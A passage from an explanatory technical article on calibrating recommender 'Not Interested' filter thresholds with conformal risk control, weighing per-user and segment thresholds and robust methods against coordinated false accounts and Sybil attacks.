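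If the platform promises each user a percentage cut, it needs even more data from users who report less. For someone who reports 0.05% of their videos, a 25% cut means a target of 0.0375%. That takes at least 2,666 lists, or more than 11 months.

These numbers shrink if the platform treats each video as a separate case, with a risk of 1 if the video passes the filter and the user reported it, and 0 otherwise.

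| One calibration case | Minimum for α = 0.225% | Time for the median user | Available per user in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of 20 videos | 444 lists | About 58 days | About 5 lists |
| A single video | 444 videos | About 3 days | About 100 videos |

Another advantage of counting single videos is that this risk never rises as λ rises. But it measures reported videos as a share of all videos on record, rather than of those the filter keeps. Suppose a user has 10,000 videos on record, and the filter keeps 1,000 of them, including 20 that the user reported. The rule gives (20 + 1)/10,001, or 0.21%, which is within the target. But the user reported 2% of the videos that are left, almost nine times the target. The two measures agree only if a safe repeat replaces every video the filter removes.

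The paper does not make clear whether each case in a user's calibration set is a single video or a whole list. De Toni and colleagues describe the set as a collection of interactions with items, which suggests single videos. But their formula adds up the risk of a whole list, and the term inside the sum is the same for every case. Taken literally, the formula counts one list Q_u times, which adds no evidence about what the user will report next.

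The test data had too few videos or lists per user for the rule as written. With 100 videos per user, the allowance alone is 1/101, or 0.99%, and with five lists it is 17%. Both exceed the target of 0.225%, so every user would get the maximum threshold and lose all new videos. Since the filter changed only about 1.5 videos per list, the simulation probably left out the allowance or handled it differently.

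Leaving out the allowance would also explain why the filter removed so little. If people report 0.2–0.3% of what they see, roughly three quarters or more of them have no reports among 100 videos. Without the allowance, the filter would remove nothing from these users' lists. But then no theorem would guarantee that the system meets its targets, and the result would only show that it did so on this dataset.

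### Why a better formula cannot remove the requirement

A more sophisticated rule would not solve this problem if it used only one person's data. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove this for any rule without random choices in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*. Their argument applies to a recommender as follows.

To guarantee an expected risk of at most 0.225% for any user whose lists come in random order, a rule has to set the maximum threshold after 100 lists with no reports. Suppose it set a lower threshold instead. A user could have 101 lists in random order and report nothing on 100 of them, but report everything on the remaining one unless the threshold were stricter than the one the rule set. The bad list comes last with a probability of 1/101. In that case, the rule sets the lower threshold after 100 clean lists, and the risk on the last list is 1. The expected risk is therefore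 at least 0.99%, more than four times the target.

This is a worst case, and few people would suddenly report a whole list. If the platform were certain that nobody would report more than 2 videos out of 20, the minimum would fall from 444 lists to 44. But Aldirawi and Guo point out that the highest risk in past data is not a valid limit, since the next case could exceed it. Their result also does not rule out methods that use other people's data, though separate thresholds are meant to avoid that.

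Calibrating a threshold for each user is much easier when the allowed error is larger. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) allows a 10% error, which requires at least nine calibration points, and gives each participant 100. Even so, some simplified versions of the method fell short of the promised accuracy in a few cases.

Like the shared guarantee, a personal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, but the platform has just one history per user. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) describes the same problem for a clinic that calibrates a model once and uses it on many patients. Guarantees for a single calibration set exist, but they are weak unless the set is very large.

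### When tastes change

By the time a user's history is long enough to calibrate on, it may be out of date. The rule assumes that a user's past lists and next list are exchangeable, which fails if the user starts to object to more of what they see or if the risk scores become less accurate for them. With a shared threshold, such changes can partly cancel out across thousands of people, but they can't when the threshold is based on one person's history.

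In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected the TikTok histories of 100 people and used an AI model to sort the videos into 100 topics. The participants saw an average of 332 videos a day. On any given day, a person's top five topics took up about half of their viewing time, but their overall top five across six months took up only 22%, because the leading topics kept changing.

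Those percentages exaggerate the change somewhat, since the top five for a single day include topics that came up often by chance. They also describe what people watched, and someone can move from cooking to football without changing how much they report. Almost all the participants were under 35. Still, at 332 videos a day, it takes 27 days to collect 8,880 videos, and the topics in a feed can change a lot in that time.

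One remedy is to give older data less weight. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, assign each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 and replace the number of cases with the sum of the weights, N_w:

(w₁R₁(λ) + … + w_QR_Q(λ) + 1) / (N_w + 1) ≤ α

In one experiment, each case has 99% of the weight of the one after it. The weights then add up to at most 99, however long the history is, so the rule cannot meet a target below 1%. For a target of 0.225%, each list must keep at least 99.775% of the weight of the next. For the median user, a list from about 40 days ago would then still count half as much as the latest one, so the rule would respond slowly to a change in taste.

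The guarantee also becomes looser as the data drift:

expected risk ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is wᵢ/(N_w + 1), and dᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the statistics would change if case i swapped places with the next one. If the weighted sum of the dᵢ is only 0.01, the limit on a user's risk rises from 0.225% to 1.225%.

### People who rarely or never report

About 71% of the Kuaishou users reported nothing during the month. Other people's reports gave them some protection from unwanted videos under a shared threshold, but these users lose that protection when each has a separate threshold. Once such a user has 444 lists without a report, even the lowest threshold passes and the filter removes nothing.

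That suits people who saw nothing they objected to, but not those who never use the button, whatever they see. A fixed target of 0.225% would also not help the 60% of reporting users who report less than 0.1% of what they see.

Separate thresholds do not protect the risk scores either, because the platform still learns the scores from everyone's data. If a group raised a creator's scores by poisoning the training data, the creator would disappear only for people with high personal thresholds.

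Honest users who report repeated videos out of boredom can still be shown more of them, but this feedback loop no longer affects anyone else.

### Starting thresholds for new users

New users have no history, so the rule as written gives them the maximum threshold. The filter then removes every new video, and these users have no repeated safe items to fill the gaps, so their lists are empty. The platform has to give them a lower starting threshold.

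De Toni and colleagues suggest giving a new user a preset tolerance and adjusting it as reports come in. They also suggest copying the tolerance of people the user is connected to, or of people who behave similarly. In 2025, De Toni and colleagues also suggested that people who seldom report could opt in to sharing signals about unwanted content with friends or a community.

A preset that does not depend on anyone's reports is safe from manipulation, but it comes with no guarantee. Copying thresholds from other people lets them influence the newcomer's threshold again. A coordinated group may need fewer accounts to exploit this than to move the shared threshold, which requires members among thousands of calibration users. Suppose the platform gives a newcomer the average threshold of 20 similar users or friends. If all 20 are honest and have thresholds of 0.80, the newcomer starts at 0.80.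 If five of them are group members who resembled or befriended the newcomer and pushed their own thresholds to 0.99, the newcomer starts at about 0.85.

Recent statistical work offers a more careful way to combine a newcomer's first data with everyone else's. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, consider data that come in groups, such as students in schools, and predict the next case in a group with only a few cases so far. If each user is treated as a group of lists, their method has four steps:

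1. Select the existing users who have more lists than the newcomer.
2. Pick one of them at random, pretend that the newcomer will have the same number of lists in total, and set that user's data aside.
3. Use half of the newcomer's lists to adapt the predictions to them.
4. Calibrate on the remaining data, with equal total weight for every user. The newcomer's missing lists count as the worst possible outcome.

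The method would need some adaptation because it guarantees coverage, not a limit on the share of reported items. It also would not prevent a coordinated group from influencing a newcomer's threshold. With 4,000 existing users in the last step, the newcomer's lists have at most 1/4,001 of the total weight, and other users' data supply nearly all the rest. The proof also assumes that all users come from the same population, but a group that reports by agreement does not.

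### Thresholds for segments of users

A platform could also divide its users into segments, for example by language or by how often they report, and calibrate one threshold for each. De Toni and colleagues mentioned this kind of calibration in 2025. Aldirawi and Guo prove that the guarantee then holds within every segment, if the people in it are exchangeable. For a target of 0.225%, each segment needs at least 444 calibration users, or about 4,444 to keep the allowance within a tenth of that target. A large platform can easily find that many.

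Whether segments limit an attack depends on how the group's members are distributed across them. Suppose a platform has 40,000 calibration users in ten equal segments, and 400 of them belong to the group and each report 2 of the 20 items on their lists. If the members are spread evenly, each segment contains 40 of them, and they use up half of the budget left after the allowance in every segment. Honest users are then no better off than with one threshold for everybody.

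If only 40 members join but all are in the same segment, they still halve that segment's budget. A group that wants to spoil one language community's feeds would therefore need a tenth of the accounts it needed before. The other nine segments would be safe, but the group could now choose whose feeds to make worse.

Dividing users by how often they report would protect those who rarely do, because anyone who reports 10% of their videos would be placed among the heavy reporters. But the coordinated group would make up a larger share of that segment. If 40% of 4,000 calibration users were heavy reporters, 40 group members would be 2.5% of the segment instead of 1% of all calibration users. Members could also report very little until the platform had assigned users to segments, then start their campaign.

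*Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an algorithm that updates as data arrive and maintains a coverage guarantee for every group. If the algorithm were applied to user segments, frequent updates would help the thresholds adjust to changing tastes, but they would also let a poisoning campaign take effect sooner.

The platform could use clustered conformal prediction, in which small groups with similar error patterns share one threshold. *pintervals* (2026) implements this method for R. The guarantee then holds for the cluster as a whole, and how far any one group may fall short depends on how similar the pooled groups are. According to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), categories with too little data to be placed in a cluster get a threshold calculated from everyone's data. In a recommender, those would be the new users, so their threshold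 would again be one that a group can manipulate.

It is also unclear how many clusters to use. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested ways to set thresholds for image categories with no calibration data. Copying the threshold of a cluster of similar categories did about as well as predicting one with a regression model. But the best number of clusters ranged from 10 to 100 across five splits of the data, so a platform that fixed the number in advance would probably do worse.

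People also belong to several segments at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations, and calibrating all 1,024 with at least 444 users each would take at least 454,656 users. Aldirawi and Guo study two ways to avoid splitting the data so finely. In a recommender, the first would give each user the strictest threshold of any segment they belong to. The second would calculate a threshold for every segment and apply the strictest one to the whole platform. Both keep the guarantee for every segment, but with the second, a group that took over one small segment would set the filter for everyone.

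## Calibrating when some accounts may be false

Separate thresholds require long histories, and thresholds for segments still pool many people's reports. A platform that pools reports has to assume that some of the accounts are false, usually without knowing which. Here an account is false if its reports, or its lack of reports, follow an agreement instead of what its user wants to see. The platform can try to put an upper limit on β, the share of false accounts, but even this is difficult because, as De Toni and colleagues note, some platforms let the same person open dozens of accounts.

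### The range of honest risk

Let m be the average risk the platform measures and h the average risk of honest users alone. The two are related through the group risk r_adv:

m = (1 − β)·h + β·r_adv

The platform knows only that r_adv is between 0 and 1. Honest risk is highest if the false accounts report nothing and lowest if they report everything, which gives this range:

max(0, (m − β)/(1 − β)) ≤ h ≤ m/(1 − β)

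If the true share of false accounts is smaller than β, h still lies within the range.

With m = 0.30% and β = 1%, honest risk is between 0 and 0.303%. In the earlier worked example, a measured risk of 0.30% meant 240 reported videos. All 4,000 users may be honest, in which case the filter has to remove a third of those videos. But 40 false accounts may have reported six videos each while the 3,960 honest users reported none, in which case honest users would need no filter.

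A larger calibration set doesn't help. With four million users, the platform would know m almost exactly, but the range would be just as wide.

| Share of false accounts β | Honest risk if false accounts can have any risk | Honest risk if no false account has a risk above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.200% to 0.300% | 0.290% to 0.300% |
| 0.2% | 0.100% to 0.301% | 0.281% to 0.301% |
| 0.3% | 0 to 0.301% | 0.271% to 0.301% |
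| 1% | 0 to 0.303% | 0.202% to 0.303% |
| 3% | 0 to 0.309% | 0 to 0.309% |

The lower end rises above zero only if β is smaller than m or if each account can add only a little to the average. The first condition is hard to meet. If the platform calibrates on everyone, including the 71% who never report, m is only about 0.087%. An app with 300 million users would then meet the condition only if fewer than about 260,000 accounts were false.

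The platform can sometimes test the second condition by checking its data for accounts in the calibration set with a risk above 0.10. It can also impose a limit by capping each account's reports.

The threshold is just as uncertain. In the earlier example with four candidate thresholds, the 40 heaviest reporters each reported two low-scoring videos, which moved the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. Suppose no other account had a risk as high as 0.10. Then 0.70 is strict enough if those 40 accounts are false, but the platform needs 0.90 if they are honest, and it cannot tell which they are from the reports alone.

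A platform could still publish both thresholds to show how much of its filtering may be unnecessary. De Toni and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the risk of intentional manipulation.

### Keeping the promise to honest users

The upper end of the range is so close to m that the platform can protect honest users from too little filtering at almost no cost. Since no account's risk is below zero,

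E[risk of next user] ≥ (1 − β) · E[risk of next honest user]

If the platform calibrates to α(1 − β) instead of α, the left side is at most α(1 − β), so the expected risk of an honest user is at most α. This removes the small excess that silent accounts could cause in the corrected limit derived earlier. The bound holds however the group coordinates, as long as the platform draws its calibration users at random from everyone it serves.

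For α = 0.225% and β = 1%, the new target is 0.22275%. The budget for 4,000 users shrinks from 9.0 to 8.9, a difference of less than two reported videos. A wrong guess about β also does little harm. If 2% of accounts are false but the platform assumed 1%, the limit for honest users is 0.2273%.

The same correction exists for conformal prediction, where α is the share of cases in which the predicted range is allowed to miss the true answer. In *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) credit the correction to Barber and colleagues (2023) and prove that no looser one is safe in general, even with unlimited calibration data.

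### Why too much filtering is harder to correct

Zhang and colleagues also calculated exactly how far contamination can stretch or shrink a predicted range. Suppose the range should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method makes it wide enough to cover the errors of about 90% of the calibration cases. If 5% of those cases are false and have enormous errors, the range has to cover 94.7% of the clean cases (0.90/0.95). If 10% are false, it has to cover all the clean cases, and its width has no upper limit. False cases with no error can shrink the range only by a limited amount.

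In simulations with 5,000 calibration points, the damage rose sharply as contamination approached 10%. On a dataset of abalone measurements, four milder kinds of contamination, such as extra noise, mostly did less harm than the worst case. That is less reassuring for a recommender, because a coordinated group may aim for the worst case.

The breaking point is therefore α, and this also holds for average risk. If a share β of accounts keep a risk of 1 at every threshold below the maximum, the average cannot fall below β, so none of those thresholds can pass once β exceeds α. Out of 4,000 accounts, this takes about 400 with a 10% target and nine with a 0.225% target.

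In federated conformal prediction, many devices contribute to one shared threshold. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes attacks in which false devices send near-zero scores to make ranges too narrow or maximal scores to make them too wide.

### Assuming the worst about some records

One defence is to choose a threshold that is provably safe as long as attackers changed no more than a stated number of records. This guarantee is called a certificate. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, developed one for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. They assume that attackers changed at most k calibration points, either by altering the inputs within fixed limits or by replacing the labels. The method searches all the calibration sets that could have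 existed before the attack and uses the most cautious threshold any of them would give. The true calibration set is among them, so the label sets still contain the right answer as often as promised.

This certificate protects only against label sets that are too small. Applied directly to reports, it would cause the harm that a coordinated group wants. In the worst case, an altered account originally reported everything, which adds as much as 1 to the summed risk. Guarding against eight such accounts would use up the 8.0 left after the allowance, just as eight group members who report everything would.

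The certificate is this conservative because it covers attackers who can erase honest users' reports. A group that only presses "Not Interested" on its own accounts cannot do that, and the small correction to α is enough to protect against such a group.

This approach is even less practical when extended to risk control. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), robust conformal risk control needs the worst-case loss for every calibration point. That work is about attackers who alter a model's inputs after calibration, but the same requirement causes problems when reports are rare. If a platform allowed for one missing report in each list of 20, every user's risk would rise by 0.05. Over 4,000 users, that would add 200 to a sum that may not exceed 9.0.

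*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) addresses a different weakness of the recommender. It proves guarantees for risks that can rise as well as fall when the setting changes, as the share of reported videos in a list can. The guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when the calibration set gains or loses one case.

Stability would also help against a group, because a stable threshold does not jump when a few accounts join. In the example with four candidate thresholds, two more members would raise the summed risk at 0.90 from 7.9 to 8.1 and move the threshold to 0.96. But the theory covers the effect of adding an ordinary new case, and a group can choose the reports that have the largest effect. A certificate against poisoning would need a limit on the change that any K accounts could cause.

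### Voting across separate calibration sets

Scholten and Günnemann offer two protections for a set of possible labels. The set is coverage reliable if attackers cannot remove a label from it, and size reliable if they cannot add one. A stricter filter, like a larger label set, is a more cautious output, so avoiding needless filtering in a recommender requires the equivalent of size reliability.

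Their defence against poisoned calibration data has four steps:

1. Assign each calibration image to one of several parts, based on its content.
2. Calculate a separate threshold from each part.
3. Use each threshold to produce a label set for the new image.
4. Keep a label only if enough of these sets contain it.

The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, with 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts and a target of 90%. Here the formula requires 18 of the 22 votes. Adding, deleting or relabelling one image affects only one part, so four poisoned images cannot remove a label that has all 22 votes, and fifteen cannot add a label that has two votes or fewer.

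The final sets contained the right label 90.2% of the time. With four poisoned images, more than 93% of the sets were provably coverage reliable. With fifteen, or 1.5% of the calibration data, more than 87% were provably size reliable. Voting therefore resisted attempts to inflate the sets much better than attempts to shrink them. The 1.5% share is larger than the 1% group in De Toni and colleagues' simulation.

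For rare reports, though, each part has to be far larger, with at least 444 users for a target of 0.225%. Suppose a platform calculates a threshold from each part and uses the median. Since 40 false accounts could all be in different parts, it needs at least 81 parts to guarantee that most contain none. Its 4,000 calibration users are enough for only nine. Collecting more users doesn't solve the problem, because at β = 1% a part of 444 users contains about four false accounts on average, however many parts there are.

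The median also needs a stricter target. At least half of the thresholds are no higher than the median, and if risk falls as λ rises, the risk at the median is no higher than at any of those. This gives:

E[risk at the median threshold] ≤ 2 · (average expected risk at the separate thresholds)

To guarantee 0.225%, the platform would need to aim for 0.1125% in each part, which requires at least 888 users per part. Most parts of that size would be free of false accounts only if β were below about 0.08%. So few false accounts, with a risk of 0.10 each, would add only 0.008 percentage points to an ordinary average. The vote would therefore help mainly against a few accounts that report nearly everything.

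Zhang and colleagues mention a newer method, EnCP (Yang and colleagues, 2026), that also splits the data into parts and takes a vote to withstand a limited number of poisoned points. Any such method has the same problem if it needs most parts to be clean.

### Subtracting the expected contamination

If the platform knew what false accounts did, it could subtract their effect. Clarkson and colleagues do this for mislabelled images. Their method uses how often people mistake each class for each of the others to estimate how the calibration scores would look with correct labels, then loosens the threshold accordingly.

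They tested the correction on photos labelled by paid workers, using 10,000 calibration images and aiming to include the right class 90% of the time. With the worst set of labels, about 40% of which were wrong, ordinary conformal prediction included the right class 99.0% of the time, but only by listing 5.5 of the ten classes on average. The correction reduced these figures to 91.7% and 2.2 classes. With 9% of labels wrong, it reduced the average from 2.0 classes to 1.55 and still included the right class 89.9% of the time.

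The researchers could calculate the confusion rates because they had clean labels for the same images. They admit that assuming a known noise level "is not very realistic". The method also assumes that errors depend only on an image's true class. The equivalent assumption for reports fails when a group reports the videos with the lowest risk scores, because errors then depend on the score as well.

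For average risk, the equivalent correction is h = (m − β·r_adv)/(1 − β). If the platform assumes that 1% of accounts are false and have a risk of 0.10, a measured risk of 0.30% gives an estimated risk of 0.202% for honest users. But if there is no coordinated group, their true risk is 0.30%, and the platform has underestimated it by a third. The correction then exposes honest users to more unwanted videos than the platform promised.

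### Removing suspicious cases before calibration

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) tests the effect of cleaning calibration data before using it. The task is to detect unusual cases, or outliers, by comparing new cases with a reference set of normal ones. If some outliers are already in the reference set, new outliers look less unusual and the detector misses more of them.

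The table gives averages across six image datasets in which 3% of the reference set were outliers. The detector was allowed to raise a false alarm for 1% of normal images.

| Treatment of the reference set | False alarms | Outliers detected, compared with no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Remove the most suspicious 3% automatically | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Check the 50 most suspicious images and remove only real outliers | 1.0% | 1.52 |
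| Use only a random sample of 50, with the outliers removed | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every outlier (impossible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Automatic removal detects the most outliers, but it breaks the guarantee because it also deletes unusual-looking normal images. A platform would break the guarantee in the same way if it dropped its 40 heaviest reporters without knowing whether they were false. Suppose all 4,000 users are honest and those 40 have each reported two videos in a list of 20. Dropping them lowers the summed risk from 12.0 to 8.0. The filter then has to remove only about two more reported videos to pass, and honest users' average risk stays at about 0.298% instead of falling to 0.225%.

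Checking the suspicious cases by hand worked almost as well as removing every outlier. But a person can see that a handwritten digit does not belong among photos of animals and vehicles, and cannot tell from a "Not Interested" report whether the user really disliked the video. The proof also covers at most α(n + 1) checks for n reference cases. With 4,000 users and a target α of 0.225%, that allows nine checks, too few for a group of 40. The method remained reliable beyond this limit in the experiments, but Bashari and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that nobody had chosen the outliers to deceive the detector.

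The small clean sample detected nothing because 50 cases are too few for a 1% false alarm rate. A platform could calibrate on a panel of users whose identities it has checked, but the panel would have to be as large as a segment with its own threshold, preferably about 4,444 people. Identity checks would not exclude real people who had agreed to report together. People willing to be checked may also report more or less often than everyone else, which would break exchangeability. Even if they were typical, the lower end of the range would fall to zero if a panel of 4,444 with an average risk of 0.30% contained more than 13 false accounts.

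## Capping and weighting each account's reports

A platform that cannot tell false accounts from honest ones can still limit how much any one account moves the threshold. The simplest methods change how the platform averages reports, and more elaborate ones weight each account by its history. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use the earlier worked example, with 4,000 calibration users, a target of 0.225% and a risk budget of 8.0 after the allowance for the next user.

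### Why the median and trimming fail

Statisticians often use the median instead of the average when a few values in a dataset may be false. A group would need almost half of all accounts to control the median risk. But a platform that calibrated on the median would filter out nothing, because most people report nothing in any given list and the median is therefore always zero. In the worked example, honest users' unfiltered lists contain 240 reported items, so at least 3,760 of the 4,000 lists contain none.

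Other percentiles are no better. A single report in a list of 20 gives a risk of 0.05, so every percentile is either zero or at least 22 times the target.

Trimming, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, keeps some of the signal but discards much of the evidence from honest users. On Kuaishou, 3.9% of the users who reported anything reported at least 1% of their videos. If these users average 3% and everyone else is at the midpoint of their row in the earlier table, the 3.9% supply about 44% of all measured risk. Even if each of them reported only 1%, the minimum for this group, they would supply 21%.

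Dropping them lowers the average from 0.27% to 0.16%. If a platform wanted 25% less unwanted content, its target would be 0.20%, which unfiltered lists would already meet. Honest users would then get no filtering, even with no group present. The trimming would also miss a group whose members each stayed just under 1%.

### Counting one report per list

A cap keeps every account in the average but limits how much each one can add. For example, if the platform counts at most one report per list of 20, no account can have a risk above 0.05.

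| Reported items in each member's list | Budget that 40 members use without a cap | Budget they use with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 2.0 |

Forty members can therefore use at most 2.0 of the 8.0, even if they report everything. The cap also weakens the LowRisk strategy. Eight members whose reported videos fill half of their lists would use 4.0 without the cap and 0.4 with it.

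A group now needs 160 members, or 4% of all users, to use up the budget. But each member only has to get one reported video into the top 20, so the cap does nothing against a large group whose members each file few reports.

The cap also undercounts reports from honest people who see several unwanted items. Suppose all 4,000 users are honest, and 160 of their unfiltered lists contain one reported item while 40 contain two. The true summed risk is 12.0, but the capped sum is 10.0, which the filter has to reduce to 8.0. If it does so by clearing the reported item from 40 of the lists that contain one, 200 reported items remain. The average risk is then 0.25% instead of the promised 0.225%.

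A platform could solve this by instead promising a limit on the share of lists that contain at least one item the user reports. With full lists of 20, a capped average of 0.225% means that this share is 4.5%. The conformal guarantee can cover this share under its usual conditions, and it needs less data because the worst possible risk for the next user falls from 1 to 0.05. Reserving 0.05 for that user leaves 8.95 for the calibration users, and a separate threshold for one person would need at least 22 lists instead of 444. These figures are derived from the rule and are not published results. However, under the new promise, a list with ten unwanted videos counts the same as a list with one.

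The platform can set a tighter cap if it measures each user over thousands of videos instead of one list. With a cap of 1% of videos, 40 members could use only 0.4 of the budget. Under the averages assumed above, honest users' measured risk would fall by 29%, which is less than the 44% that trimming discards.

Any such cap applies to each account separately, so an attacker can get around it with Sybil accounts, which are many accounts run by one person or organisation.

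### Limiting each voter's effect on a score

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study what limiting each voter's influence can guarantee when people vote on only a few of many items. They call a voting method L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L, so F malicious voters can move a score by at most F · L. The mean and the median lack this property when voters can submit any number, because an item may have only one or two voters, and a single false vote can then change its score by any amount.

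Their alternative is a regularised median. It gives each item the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the score from voter n. The first term pulls the result towards zero. With L = 1, one voter who gives an otherwise unrated item a 10 moves its score from 0 to 1, and it takes ten such voters to bring it to 10. This would suit a platform that keeps a separate score for each creator, where a few dozen accounts could otherwise outvote the handful of honest people who rated a small one.

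The regularised median of users' risks would not help with a shared threshold, because it is zero for the same reason as the ordinary median. The ordinary average is already resilient here, because no user's risk can exceed 1, so one account among 4,000 can move it by at most 0.025 percentage points. But nine accounts can together move it by 0.225 percentage points, which is the whole target. Capping reports at one per list raises the number of accounts needed to 180.

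Allouah and colleagues also propose a clipped mean, which limits how far any score can lie from the regularised median. The limit relaxes as more people vote, until the clipped mean equals the ordinary mean. This makes sense against a fixed number of attackers, whose effect shrinks as the number of voters grows. But a group that makes up 1% of all users grows along with the calibration set, so relaxing the limit would restore the group's influence.

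The full method, Mehestan, also puts strict and lenient voters on a common scale. This requires any two voters to have judged at least two of the same items, and each voter to have given those items different scores. With reports, two people would each need to have seen the same two videos and reported exactly one. That will rarely happen when most people press the button a few times a month.

### Influence that accounts earn

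A platform can place more trust in accounts whose past ratings proved useful. Similar taste alone is a poor basis for trust. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbour algorithms, which are commonly used to recommend what similar users like, are highly susceptible to manipulation.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method with a provable limit on damage. Their Influence Limiter, from 2007, judges every account by how much it helps one target user. If that user is Ana, it works as follows:

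1. The system records its current prediction of how Ana will rate an item.
2. Another account rates the item, and the system lets this rating move the prediction as far as the account's limit allows.
3. Ana later rates the item herself, which shows whether the move made the prediction better or worse.
4. The system raises the account's limit by the improvement or lowers it by the damage.

Each account can initially do at most c/n of damage, where n is the number of false accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage it can tolerate. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.001 of damage. An account that has improved predictions by a total of 0.05 can do at most 0.051 of damage on the next item. No account can do more than 0.001 of net damage, so 1,000 accounts together can do at most 1. To gain as much influence as possible, an account has to rate honestly.

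Honest newcomers start with the same tiny limit, so the system ignores most of the information they provide at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). In 2008, they proved that any method with the same protection must have a loss of this order in the worst case. An attacker who guesses at random will sometimes be right, and the system needs many ratings to tell a lucky guesser from someone who knows Ana's taste.

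Resisting large attacks is practical because the loss grows only logarithmically with the number of false accounts the system is designed to withstand. With c at 1, preparing for a million false accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the loss. But a system that had to withstand an unlimited number would have to discard all reports from honest users.

The Influence Limiter counts only the immediate change in a prediction. An attacker could still submit a rating that does little harm at first but distorts predictions once later ratings arrive.

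### Trust from one user's own reactions

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, takes a similar approach to recommending news stories and files. It keeps a separate trust score for every voter for each user, and all scores start at zero. Voters can only mark items as good. The system recommends an item if its voters have a combined trust of at least 1. If no item reaches 1, the system picks one at random.

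Trust changes after the user reacts. If Ana likes an item that the system picked at random, the voters whose trust is zero split 0.5 equally, and then the trust of everyone who voted for the item doubles. If she dislikes any recommended item, its voters lose half their trust. For example, if five accounts with zero trust voted for a random story that she liked, each receives 0.1, which doubles to 0.2. If two of them also voted for the next random story she likes, their trust doubles again, to 0.4 each.

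No account gains trust when Ana likes an item that had already reached 1. This rule stops false accounts from building a good record by voting for items she would have received anyway. It also means that honest voters sometimes earn no trust for good advice.

The method relies on a few active people who share Ana's taste. If D such people together voted for a large part of the good items, the number of bad recommendations grows with D · log M, where M is the highest number of false voters on any one item. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the worst case, even if honest people also cast negative votes. If half of all items are good and five such people together voted for 60% of the good ones, their formula gives a limit of about 1,200 bad recommendations in total against 10 billion false voters, and still about 530 against 10,000.

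A test of the method used a year of votes from the news site Digg, with about 36,000 stories and 45 million votes. Each story had an average of 1,239 honest votes. With up to 10 billion false voters on each story, about 12% of recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 4% for a user who had used the system for a month before the attack began.

Even 4% is too high for "Not Interested", because honest users in the worked example report only 0.30% of an unfiltered list. The two figures measure different things, since a dull news story counts as bad on Digg whether or not anyone would report it. But DSybil's guarantee is for settings where bad items are common and users say which items they liked. DSybil also ignores other people's negative votes, so a report could only serve as Ana's own judgment of a recommendation.

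### A guarantee for every group of honest users

Both methods judge accounts separately for each user. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, which appeared at a conference in 2016, learns from everyone's experience at once and still protects groups with incompatible tastes. The protocol decides whether a proposed interaction should go ahead, such as showing a certain video to a certain user. It keeps a table of probabilities P, with one entry for each pair, and works like this:

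1. All the probabilities start at 1.
2. When a pair comes up, the interaction goes ahead with the probability in the table, and the user reports how good or bad it was.
3. A learning algorithm uses all the results so far to choose two numbers for every pair, a cut C and a join J.
4. The protocol updates each probability.

new P = P − C · P + J · (1 − P)

If P is 0.80, C is 0.25 and J is 0.05, the new probability is 0.61. Small steps like this let the protocol build up complicated patterns without requiring advance knowledge of who is honest.

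The guarantee compares honest users with an ideal in which they interact only with each other and with a set of good items. Over T interactions, their total payoff falls short of that ideal by at most an amount proportional to

ρ · ∛(N · T²)

where N is the number of users and items, and ρ is the largest payoff from one interaction. This holds for every group of honest users simultaneously. People who hate football and people who love it can both get close to their own ideal, which suits "Not Interested" better than a single verdict on each video. The average shortfall per interaction halves when everyone has eight times as many interactions.

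However, the items count towards N. The Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues analysed in 2025 contain 10 million videos and 56 million viewings. With ρ set to 1 and the constant factor left out, the formula allows a shortfall of about 0.56 per viewing. If each reported video counts as a loss of 1, a platform that filtered nothing would lose only about 0.003 per viewing. Grouping the videos into 1,000 topics would lower the allowed shortfall to about 0.054, which is still 18 times that loss. Actual performance could be far better than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

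Christiano also notes that the protocol handles only one interaction at a time, depends on a central planner, and gives honest users no reason to follow it if they could gain by deviating.

### Agreement across viewpoints

X's Community Notes compares raters with one another. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the model at the core of the system, which Meta also uses:

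predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which typically corresponds to political orientation. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of that support. i_n captures the rest, which is the note's helpfulness across viewpoints, and typically has to exceed 0.40.

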